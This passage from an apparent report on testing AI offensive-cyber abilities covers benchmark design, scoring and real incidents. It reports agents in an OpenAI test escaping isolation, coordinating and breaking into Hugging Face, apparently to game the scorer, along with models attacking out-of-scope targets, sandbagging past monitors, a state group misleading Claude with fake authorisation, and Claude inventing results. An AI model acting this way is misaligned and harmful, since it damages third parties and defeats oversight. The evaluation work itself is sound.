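This also avoids the expense that worried EquiStamp's chief executive, since the tester doesn't have to buy a zero-day if the model is supposed to find one. The drawback is that nobody knows whether one exists. A model that fails on a range with a planted attack path must have missed something, but if it fails to get into a fully updated phone, there may have been no flaw it could reach from where it started.

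Irregular deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each challenge before any model attempts it. The estimate depends on factors such as the programming language, how closely researchers have already examined the code, how often people have found flaws in it, and how many steps an attack would probably need. For a phone, Irregular starts with the nearest piece of software, such as the browser, and adjusts the score for the device and the objective. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite.

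Irregular uses hidden markers to give credit for partial progress. A phone's browser shouldn't be able to tell which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the objective. Human experts check unclear cases, and an AI grader helps them read the transcripts.

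Real products keep changing, which makes scores hard to compare. An update can fix a flaw overnight, and a secret bug can become public within a week, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*. Irregular therefore records the exact versions, settings and scoring rules of each test as a snapshot. Models are comparable only if they attempt the same snapshot at about the same time, because a challenge gets easier once the flaw is public, even if the tested software stays the same.

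When a model finds a new flaw in a product, Irregular reports it to the maker, who fixes it and may publish the details. This protects the product's users, but it also means Irregular can't reuse the flaw to test whether later models can discover something new. AISI, by contrast, can keep running Zero Energy as long as it keeps the solutions private.

### What the difficulty bands measured

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 on the same snapshot. Irregular breaks the results down by predicted difficulty:

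| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions of difficulty were not very accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular says that a single prediction may be wrong and that readers should look at the whole suite, but the averages for whole bands are also in the wrong order. Perhaps features that make a target hard for people, such as unreadable code, are less of an obstacle for models. Solving Hard challenges therefore doesn't show that a model has reached a definite level of skill. The comparison between the two models is more reliable, because both faced the same targets.

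The Elite band is also small, with seven challenges according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket. If those seven were a random sample of similar targets, a model that could break 41% of them would still fail on all seven about one time in forty. So solving none of the seven doesn't rule out a substantial success rate.

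The individual discoveries are probably the strongest evidence in Irregular's report. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in the latest version of a widely used open-source database and used it to run commands on the server. An intruder already inside a company could use a similar exploit for lateral movement. The model also found that an app with permission to read a phone's text messages could change or delete them.

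A test on a real product can still be unrealistic. GPT-6 Astra ran its own code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which stops a compromised web page from affecting the rest of the computer. In an ordinary installation, the attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

The tests also involve a single product more often than a whole network. The future extensions Irregular names include challenges that require moving between several machines or avoiding alarms. FrontierCyber is excellent on software, one of the six properties of realism, but it therefore offers little on layout, users or defenders. CyScenarioBench covers more of these properties, but its network is invented. A model that does well on both benchmarks could probably combine the skills, though neither tests this directly.

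OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity roughly matches this division. A model can reach that level in two ways. One is a start-to-finish attack on a hardened target, which a range like Zero Energy can test. The other is developing working zero-day exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, and testers need real products to check for that ability.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", while Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. These findings are compatible because OpenAI also ran its own tests. Socket reports that in one of them, GPT-6 Astra took less than 12 hours to develop a working exploit against a hardened operating-system kernel. The exploit gave an ordinary user greater privileges. One kernel isn't "many" systems, but the lack of a successful attack in Irregular's tests isn't strong evidence against OpenAI's rating either.

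### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the large US defence contractor Booz Allen, introduced the Cyber Weapon Index and ranked 18 American and Chinese models. Each model controlled an attacking machine and tried to take over an Active Directory network, once with a stolen login and once without one. The network score depends on how far the model got through seven stages, from reconnaissance to administrative control. The index averages this score with one for finding vulnerabilities in real compiled software.

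Claude Mythos came first with 80 points. When given a login, it took control of the network in every attempt. Booz Allen says it also succeeded from outside, where every other model failed. Three other models took full control at least occasionally, and four got as far as lateral movement. All but one of the 18 models got into the network.

Booz Allen calls the network "live" and "defended". It scored the test from network traffic, security logs and intrusion-detection sensors, which is better than relying on the models' own accounts, which sometimes describe successes that didn't happen. But these sources record attacks without stopping them, and Booz Allen doesn't say whether anything or anyone responded to the alerts. "Defended" could therefore mean anything from an active security team to a set of logs that somebody read afterwards. Booz Allen also doesn't give the number of machines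 or describe the protections on them.

Booz Allen also doesn't say how many times it repeated each test, so "every attempt" could mean three or thirty. By the method used for AISI's ranges, three successes out of three would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, while ten out of ten would raise that lower limit to 69%.

Some of the results are puzzling without the scoring rules. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50 for attacking the network but got no further than stealing credentials, while GLM-5.2 scored 47 even though it took control of the network at least once. This may be because Claude Opus 4.8 was more consistent. Booz Allen also writes that models of all kinds scored near the maximum on a planted vulnerability, yet eight of the 18 models have a vulnerability score of zero. That discrepancy can't be explained without seeing the detailed results.

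The most useful finding may be how much the software around a model affects its performance. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only initial access on its own, but a Claude Sonnet model rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen connected it to an attack harness, a program that supplies tools, memory and feedback. Booz Allen doesn't publish the score. If the result is right, testing a model with poor tools could badly understate its danger, even on a perfect replica of a network.

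Safeguards also make the ranking harder to interpret. When Booz Allen (2026) expanded the index to 30 models in October, it had no special access to Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8, so it tested the public versions, which refused to attack. Their low attack scores therefore don't measure what the models can do. AISI avoided this problem because developers gave it versions with the safeguards off. Booz Allen, a major defence contractor, couldn't get such versions from every developer, so access was a bigger obstacle for it than building the network.

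### Models that recognise a test

Poor realism can also change how a model behaves. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes an AISI experiment that used no real network. Other language models made up the response to each of GPT-6 Astra's actions. AISI gave the model a difficult cybersecurity challenge to see whether it would attack targets outside its scope. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

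GPT-6 Astra frequently considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. AISI didn't know how much this affected the model's behavior. If the model attacked only targets it correctly believed were fake, the results would be weaker evidence about how it behaves on real systems. But AISI noted that other models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope.

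A model could also do worse on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform, seemed able to do so in ways that escaped monitors designed to detect it. This doesn't show that it underperformed on any cyber range, and its high scores there make that unlikely. But it is another reason to be careful about reading a failure as a lack of ability, especially on a network that looks artificial. Real phones and databases offer fewer signs of a test, although an app with a strange, unique name might be one.

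### How quickly the tests wear out

Commercial tests become too easy about as fast as public ones. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a sharp rise in scores on private challenges that models had almost never solved before. Irregular still thought at the time that models struggled in open-ended or noisy environments. GPT-6 Astra later scored 59% on CyScenarioBench, 32 points higher than a model released about two months earlier. Another rise of that size would bring the average score above 90%.

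The Cyber Weapon Index is becoming outdated at a similar rate. In early September, one model had what Booz Allen considers full autonomous capability, and by 28 October three did. The new leader, Claude Opus 5, took complete control of the network in every attempt, with and without a login. Booz Allen can still rank such models by how well they find vulnerabilities, but its network can no longer show which of two models is the better intruder if both succeed every time.

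FrontierCyber should last longer, because Irregular can add new products and most of the Medium and Hard challenges remain unsolved. A seller of networks can also make its networks harder, but has to pay people each time, while software companies improve the defences of FrontierCyber's targets for their own reasons.

David Slater of Armadin raised a more basic objection in July 2026, telling Axios that testers were "very far away from measuring" whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. His company's agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and by the end of 2025 the company considered those benchmarks useless. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it benefits if customers distrust the alternatives, but his criticism of the older tests was fair.

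Slater's claim is less convincing as a description of the best tests later that year. A working attack on the latest version of a popular database is dangerous in a real environment, because thousands of companies may be running the same software. Slater was still right on the narrower question of how often a model could get from such a flaw to serious damage while competent defenders tried to stop it, because nobody had measured that.

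### Who pays for the tests

Many evaluators depend on the companies whose models they test. Axios describes Irregular as working closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, Irregular doesn't say who paid for the work, but it praises OpenAI's commitment to testing and security. Evaluators face the pressure that Lawrence Chan described, because one that embarrasses a developer may not get early access to its next model.

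This could push the results in either direction. A developer may want a low score so that it can release a model with fewer restrictions, or a high one because it sells the model to security teams. Irregular reported a large increase in dangerous capability, which doesn't look like an attempt to play down the risk. A more likely problem is that the developer influences which tests are run and how much weight they get. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that informed its decision about the "Critical" level from others that it lists as "additional informational assessments". OpenAI decides which results go in which list.

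Companies that sell defences have the opposite incentive, since frightening results help them sell their products. Booz Allen (2026) announced its index together with Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers. Its report says that coordinated "counter-AI" methods cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests, but doesn't describe those tests. The threat and the remedy might both be real, but customers should want someone other than the seller to measure at least one of them.

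Gray Swan, an AI security company, tries to separate its paid and public work. When it launched a public tracker of AI risks in December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) said that, unlike in its private evaluations for AI developers, it funds the tracker's evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Others can examine and reuse the results. This is better than asking readers to trust the company, but Gray Swan still has AI developers as clients, and it created 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which also releases AI models.

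A state evaluator doesn't need developers as customers, although AISI still depends on their cooperation. For a private evaluator, the most useful protection would be an agreement, signed before testing starts, that it may publish the basic test conditions and the scores, whatever the scores are.

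## University-built networks and industrial testbeds

University researchers often publish the test network itself as well as the scores, so others can inspect the network, attack it with newer models or add something the builders left out. But these researchers rarely get early access to unreleased models and, unlike SpecterOps' consultants, they don't break into clients' networks for a living.

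### AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a large open test that a group at Fudan University in Shanghai released in June 2026. In the first of its two parts, a model attacks 15 real web applications from outside, including WordPress. They contain 110 vulnerabilities: 18 zero-days, 56 already public and 36 that the researchers wrote. The second part has eight networks modelled on companies, with 156 internal machines in total. The model gets the address of an exposed server and has to break in and work its way inwards.

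Only 43 of the 156 machines are on a planted attack path. The other 113 are decoys or ordinary supporting services, which give the networks some of the clutter that AISI's Zero Energy lacked. This clutter slowed the models down because they spent many steps on machines with nothing to exploit. An experienced human tester would have tried the most promising machines first.

The researchers tested six AI systems with three levels of hints. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best. These are its average success rates over three attempts:

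| Hints | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| The vulnerable pages, or the network's layout | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| Also the type of each web vulnerability, or specific flaws in the network | 33.0% | 46.3% |

Naming the vulnerable page doubled the success rate on the web applications, so finding that page was evidently the hard part. But providing the layout of a company network hardly helped. If this holds more generally, a network diagram is less useful to an AI intruder than a list of the network's flaws, and owners might risk less than they fear by showing a tester the diagram. But these networks had only 15 to 23 machines each, and a diagram may be more useful in a bigger one.

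Without hints, the other five systems averaged between 6% and 15% on the company networks. Claude Opus 4.7's score excludes 12 attempts in which it refused to continue. Results varied a lot between attempts. In one, GPT-5.5 tried a ready-made exploit on a vulnerable server and failed, while in another it wrote its own and got in. GPT-5.5's score rises from 31.7% to 43.9% if a target counts as solved when any of the three attempts succeeded. The higher figure may be more relevant for an intruder who can keep trying.

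The time limit probably lowered the scores. Fudan limited each attempt to two hours, but GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five, so it would have failed Zero Energy every time under that limit. The six systems are also older than the Astra models, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models could do by the end of 2026.

### How Fudan checked success

The test independently verifies what the models report. For the web applications, the model has to submit a working attack that causes a visible effect. For example, to prove that it can extract data from a database, it has to read out a random string that the researchers put there. The software then checks that the attack used one of the vulnerable pages on its list, so that a model doesn't get credit for one flaw by exploiting another.

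In the company networks, the model leaves a marker file on each machine it takes over. On some machines the file has to go in a folder that only an administrator can write to, so placing it there shows that the model has full control.

These checks make false successes unlikely, but they can miss real ones. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, that let an attacker write files outside the intended folder. The flaw wasn't on the list, so the researchers had to confirm it by hand, and it didn't count towards the score.

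The researchers reported the 18 listed zero-days to the software's developers before using them, so they presumably found the flaws themselves rather than buying them at the prices that worried EquiStamp's chief executive.

### What the defended networks revealed

Four of the eight networks require the model to evade defences. Antivirus software blocks common attack tools, and in some networks a language model plays a defender who reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans. The defences also include honeypots, which are fake services set up only to catch intruders. Some machines restart periodically, so an intruder that hasn't prepared a way back in loses its access.

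When the antivirus software deleted the small program the models were using to control a server, they could rewrite the program and quickly regain access. But they repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs. This fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evading detection than its predecessor. Liu and colleagues don't compare the same networks with the defences on and off, so it is unclear how many attacks the defences stopped.

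Some failures had nothing to do with defences. In one network, the route to the objective went through a company wiki that contained a password for the company's source code system. The models took over the wiki's server but didn't search the wiki properly, so they never found the password. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed specifically to break into systems, failed there too.

The networks also leave out phishing, cloud accounts and Windows domains, the groups of machines that Active Directory controls. They run in containers, like the CTFs that Ghanem found too simple, but here the researchers divided the containers into separate networks. A tester who wanted Active Directory could add GOAD, a free practice network. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated hacking tests, rates GOAD the closest to a real company's Active Directory among the testbeds it compares.

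### Rebuilding the Equifax network

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic have copied a real company's network without secret data. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents MHBench, a collection of test networks that includes a replica of the network breached at the US credit bureau Equifax in 2017. The replica, based on a congressional report on the breach, has two web servers with the same flaw in Apache Struts, a program for building websites, and 48 databases of invented customer records. One web server holds a file with login details for every database, as one did at Equifax. Another MHBench network was inspired by the Colonial Pipeline breach and other attacks on industrial systems.

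The public record had gaps. For example, it was unclear whether Equifax's file also contained passwords for other systems, so the researchers assumed that it didn't. A bigger problem is that the replica's 50 machines are two web servers and 48 databases, so every machine is either a way in or something to steal. A breach report traces the intruders' path, so it covers little of the network they never visited, where another intruder might get lost or find an easier route. Equifax's own engineers, rather than an intelligence agency, would be the people to ask about those parts.

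MHBench has grown from 10 networks to 40, with 22 to 50 machines each. A program designed the 30 newest by choosing subnetworks, machines and vulnerabilities partly at random, then checking that every objective could be reached. Testing a model on 40 networks is a much better way to find out whether its success depends on one particular design than testing it on a single range.

The same researchers built Incalmo, software that sits between a language model and the network. The model chooses from five general tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs translate the chosen task into commands. Claude Sonnet 4 reached at least one objective on 37 of the 40 networks when it used Incalmo, but on only 3 when it used an ordinary command line and instructions written with an expert's help.

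That measure is generous, because reaching one objective in any of five attempts counted as a success. Claude with Incalmo reached every objective on only 9 networks, even with all five attempts combined. The networks also had no defenders. Anthropic's *cyber toolkits*, a June 2025 summary of the ten-network version, says the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind. The 37 successes therefore show what a model can do with tools that suit the test, and it may do less in an unfamiliar company's network.

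Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, lists the networks among the evaluations for the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Around January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on the Equifax replica in 2 of 5 attempts using only a command line instead of the Incalmo toolkit. On five of the nine networks tested, it made no meaningful progress without the toolkit.

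Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the Struts flaw immediately and wrote an exploit without looking anything up. The same approach would work just as well on a real unpatched server. But the Equifax breach is famous, so the model had probably also read about the file of passwords. Any replica based on public reports has this problem, because its solution is already public. The builders could check how much this matters by hiding the passwords somewhere else and running the model again.

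### Defenders that lock everyone out

By April 2026 another group had added defenders to MHBench. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first let Claude Opus 4.6 attack eight undefended networks for an hour each. The model captured 67 of the 164 flags (hidden strings that count as objectives), including 20 of 30 on a network with 30 machines.

In a further test, a second AI agent defended the 30-machine network. The attacker still captured between 18 and 21 flags when the defender controlled only one machine, mostly by bypassing it, but captured none when the defender had administrator access to every machine. The defence with full access cost $1.31.

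The defender in MHBench won by setting firewalls that made every server unreachable. At a real company, this would take down the website and stop staff from working. MHBench has no simulated customers or employees, so blocking all access gets a perfect score. It would be a much better test if it included simulated customers and the defender lost points whenever they couldn't use the website.

The same researchers also tried a commercial range that simulates a technology company. With an AI defender in place, the attacker took over 6 of the 13 machines instead of 11, and the attack took 12 hours instead of 4. The defender changed the administrator's password, but its monitoring system recorded the new one. That system still had a default password, so the attacker logged in to it and read the new administrator password. These were single runs, and most of the researchers work for two companies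 in the business, Alias Robotics and the range seller CYBER RANGES. But the attack shows why a test network should include defenders' tools, since an intruder can use them too.

### A water plant in Singapore

Universities have built small industrial plants for tests on physical equipment. One of the best known is Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It opened in 2015 with support from Singapore's Ministry of Defence and covers about 90 square metres, according to *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning* (2024). The university developed it with some government funding, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it needed state secrets.

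SWaT cleans real water in six stages, including chemical dosing, fine filtration and reverse osmosis, which forces water through a membrane. Industrial controllers like those used by utilities run each stage. *Finding Causally Different Tests for an Industrial Control System* (2023) reports 36 sensors and describes a layered network that follows an industrial security standard. It also mentions a simulator that researchers can use without visiting the plant.

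Published descriptions disagree about the plant's scale. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) calls it "full-scale", while others call it scaled down. "Scaled down" is more accurate, because the plant produces up to five gallons a minute, or 7,200 gallons a day, which is about what two dozen American households use. The controllers should still respond to commands as they would in a larger plant, but the timing may differ, because a small tank can overflow before an operator at a real waterworks would need to react.

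Researchers have attacked SWaT in many ways. For one widely used dataset, they ran the plant normally for seven days and then carried out 36 attacks over four days. Some attacks were meant to overflow or drain tanks, and others to break pipes or stop the filtration, according to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025). *On Ladder Logic Bombs in Industrial Control Systems* (2017) describes hiding malicious instructions in the programs that run the plant's controllers. *Attack Rules* (2021) describes using machine learning to generate attacks on the plant.

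These studies mostly concern what an intruder can do after reaching the controls, or how to detect it. SWaT therefore complements networks such as MHBench, which test how an intruder gets that far. The plant also offers a good way to measure success. Researchers define a safe range for each sensor, and an attack succeeds if it pushes the true reading outside that range, so a model can't pass just by finding a file or claiming to have opened a valve.

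No one seems to have published a test of a language-model agent attacking SWaT. The closest equivalent is an experiment in which Anthropic and a US national laboratory had Claude recreate an attack on a model water plant. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers a seven-step attack on an industrial range, but AISI built that range for AI tests. Running the same models on SWaT would show whether they can also attack a plant that engineers designed long before AI intrusion was a concern.

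### Synthetic power grids

A university can't build a small working copy of a national power grid, and *GridForge* (2026) notes that researchers who get access to the restricted US data can't publish a model of the real network. Engineers therefore use synthetic grids, which are fictitious but resemble real grids statistically.

*EPIGRIDS* (2026) outlines the most common way to make one:

1. Researchers place substations and electricity demand on a map, using public geographic data and statistics.
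2. They add transmission lines and adjust them until the network meets criteria taken from real grids.
3. They calculate how power would flow through the grid and refine the design until it could work.

The criteria have to come from someone who has seen real data. *Statistically Characterizing the Electrical Parameters of the Grid Transformers and Transmission Lines* (2017) reports typical values measured from a large sample of working equipment in two real power systems. Publishing only the statistics is another way to let outsiders use the owners' restricted data without seeing it.

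*An Open Synthetic Test System for the Jordanian Transmission Grid* (2026) describes a synthetic grid whose structure closely matches that of a real one. It has 1.21 lines for each node, compared with a benchmark of 1.22 for real grids, and the total length of its 132-kilovolt lines is within 5% of the Jordanian utility's figure. When the researchers simulated 196 failures of single components, the grid stayed within its limits in 94% of them. But they warn that a similar structure doesn't mean the grid operates like the real one.

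A grid can also match the averages but have quite different weak points. Two grids could each have 1,000 substations and 1,220 lines, or 1.22 lines per substation, with the two halves joined by a single line in the first grid and by twenty in the second. An attacker who disconnected one line could split only the first grid in two. Researchers check other statistics too, which would probably rule out such an extreme case. Still, nobody can tell from averages which particular line a real grid depends on, and the restrictions protect that kind of information.

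These models describe the flow of electricity and contain no computers to break into, which is a bigger omission for an AI intrusion test. A tester would have to add the control-room software, the protective relays and the network between them, then let the intruder's commands open and close breakers in the simulation. The tester could then use the synthetic grid to estimate how many customers would lose power. The estimate would be reasonable for a typical grid of that kind, but not for any particular country's grid.

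### Publishing the network

The group that added defenders to MHBench could do so because Carnegie Mellon had released the code. Sharing also spreads the cost of building and maintaining networks, and it lets critics find weaknesses such as the missing machines in the Equifax replica. Closed platforms are less dependable. Hack The Box shut down Battlegrounds, a live attack-and-defence service that researchers had used to test AI agents, and according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, nobody can now reproduce those tests.

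But publishing a test makes memorisation more likely, and a model may also look up the answers during the test. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags on one Hack The Box lab, but the researchers noticed that it had found published solutions online. They could confirm only 14 flags as its own work. Fudan's test lets agents download extra tools from the internet, so anyone who repeats it now needs to stop them from downloading the test's own files.

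Training data shouldn't have inflated Fudan's first results, because the version of GPT-5.5 it tested dates from April 2026, two months before the networks were released. Models trained later may have the networks in their training data, which would make a higher score harder to interpret.

Knowing about the Struts flaw is a real skill, because an intruder could use it on any company that hadn't fixed it. A model's score can be misleading when the model relies on remembered details that are useless on other networks, such as which of two servers holds the password file.

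Fresh networks keep the same kinds of flaw but change the details. MHBench's generator and MITRE's CyberLayer can both produce them, and MHBench's creators have suggested holding some tests back. A tester could run a new model on ten published networks and ten fresh ones, and treat much higher scores on the published ones as a sign of memorisation. But the fresh networks would draw on the same stock of vulnerabilities, so a model trained on the published networks might still do better on the fresh ones than on a real company's network.

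Hand-built networks are harder to replace. Six senior security experts worked on Fudan's test, and they would have to repeat part of that work for every new version. Rebuilding the SWaT water plant for each new model would be impractical, but its operators could change the passwords, network addresses and control programs between tests and keep the same pumps and tanks.

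## Intrusions into real systems as a check on test networks

Changing the details of a test network can reveal whether a model memorised it. To check whether the network resembles a real one, evaluators can instead compare results on it with what AI systems have done to real organisations. Several of the public cases happened during tests, so they also help show whether governments contain AI attackers better than companies do.

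### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

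The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security companies doing authorised tests. Claude then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, collected credentials, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators intervened mainly to approve the attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so one person could have supervised several intrusions at once.

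Claude also claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. On a test network, a false claim simply fails the automatic check, but a real intruder may waste hours on it or attract attention by trying a bad password.

Test range results from the time look much less alarming. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step company network, until AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month Anthropic detected the campaign, made no progress on more than half of the MHBench networks it attacked with only a command line.

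But those models worked alone, while GTG-1002 had built software that divided the attack into small tasks, tracked progress and connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools. The closest test to this setup was probably the one with Incalmo, the toolkit that made the older Claude Sonnet 4 far more successful on MHBench. A model that can't finish a range alone may still be very useful to people who can get it past the steps where it fails.

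Anthropic's tests had also shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. Anthropic had expected progress to continue but was struck by how quickly the capabilities appeared in large-scale attacks. The tests correctly showed that capabilities were growing, but they were less useful for predicting when someone would combine those capabilities in an attack.

The campaign also weakens the argument that realistic tests need secret knowledge of foreign spies' methods. The group was state-backed, yet it relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that any range builder can download. But Anthropic could see only what the group did through Claude. Evidence suggests that the group handed its access to other teams after the first break-ins, and those teams may have used less common tools.

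### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit software flaws and recover a hidden string. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be very persistent. OpenAI had switched off their cyber safeguards and meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents. The agents got around the isolation, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and some attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

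OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for several other internal services. They went from running code on one machine to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets, but no evidence of tampering with the public models.

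METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The ones that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been told to exploit a flaw that couldn't be exploited. One agent organised the others and gave out hundreds of assignments.

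In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. METR is probably right about most of them, since it could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from about 17,600 recovered actions. But some agents downloaded private benchmark files, so both motives may have played a part.

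METR's investigation was independent but limited. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI didn't pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledges that some of its editing decisions were affected by a wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

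### What the ranges had predicted

By May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had completed both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, so by July it was no surprise that a frontier model could carry out a long chain of attack steps. But The Last Ones was small and weakly defended. Hugging Face was a bigger target, and its monitoring eventually caught the intruders.

The ranges were a poorer guide to how the attack would work. In the published runs, one agent attacks one network with a fixed budget. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents shared what they had learned, so one discovery could help all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and the internal model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. But one GPT-5.6 agent repeated an exploit that another agent had already worked out, and ran code on a production machine. Hugging Face's access controls then stopped it from going much further. Testing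 GPT-5.6 by itself gives a fair idea of what it can discover, but not of what it can do with a stronger model's discoveries.

The agents also used resources outside Hugging Face's network, including credentials that its users had accidentally published. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents relied heavily on exposed credentials, and that the attack was new in its speed and autonomy but used familiar techniques. A range without internet access, such as Zero Energy, lacks these leaked credentials unless its builders invent some.

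The intrusion also gives some idea of what difference a security team might have made on Zero Energy. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, but 11 and 12 July were a weekend, and by then the agents already had administrative access. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the response was slower at the weekend. So a range with monitoring but nobody on duty may be more realistic than it seems.

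### Frontier models in the UK's own defences

The UK government has also tried the models on its own software. For a month, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the government's technology department, ran weekly sessions at which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to look for flaws in their published code. The centre warned in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (June 2026) that testing in synthetic environments "gives a limited understanding of real-world use".

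They made 407 findings for £13,000 in model costs, or about £32 each, not counting the salaries of the people who checked the results. Some findings were already known and covered by other protections, but others were new and critical, including flaws that could have let an outsider run code. The teams fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The trial is good evidence that the models can find real flaws cheaply, but it doesn't test how well results on ranges predict real intrusions. The models read source code and didn't break into a live network, so they didn't need to move laterally or avoid detection. The centre also doesn't compare the number of flaws each model found with its score on a range. Its warning about synthetic tests is sensible, but the trial doesn't measure how misleading those tests are.

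The centre also found that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it, and that many models near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. Models seem to differ more clearly on ranges. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on longer ranges. Code scanning is closer to the narrow tasks, so a government that judged models by this trial might underestimate how much the best ones differ in their ability to break into networks.

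The government's advantage in the trial was that its staff knew which weaknesses other protections already covered and had the authority to fix the rest. A company has the same advantage with its own software. The trial relied little on secret knowledge, because anyone could have scanned the same public code. The centre plans to extend the work to closed code, which outsiders would need permission to scan.

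AISI has also used models on something closer to a live system, its own cloud research platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used models to look for mistakes in the platform's set-up. The Zero Energy range had no cloud services, so this exercise covers part of what that range lacked. Any organisation could do the same with a platform it controls, subject to the cloud provider's rules.

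### Tests that reached real organisations

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, other organisations looked through their own records or reported similar incidents.

| Who was testing | When | What happened | Cause or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Agents defeated the network controls |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | From April 2026 | Claude models broke into three organisations | A misunderstanding left internet access on |
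| OpenAI, with Irregular | Disclosed 4 August 2026 | Models broke into a real website | Internet access was on by mistake |
| Meta, with Irregular | Disclosed 5 August 2026 | A model broke into a company | An error in the set-up |
| Google, with Irregular | May 2026 | Gemini broke into three companies | A test that Irregular ran |
| AISI | 25–28 July 2026 | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets | Internet access was on deliberately |

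Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the most detailed company account. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude got into real systems. The prompts said there was no internet access, so Claude at first mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. In another, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers.

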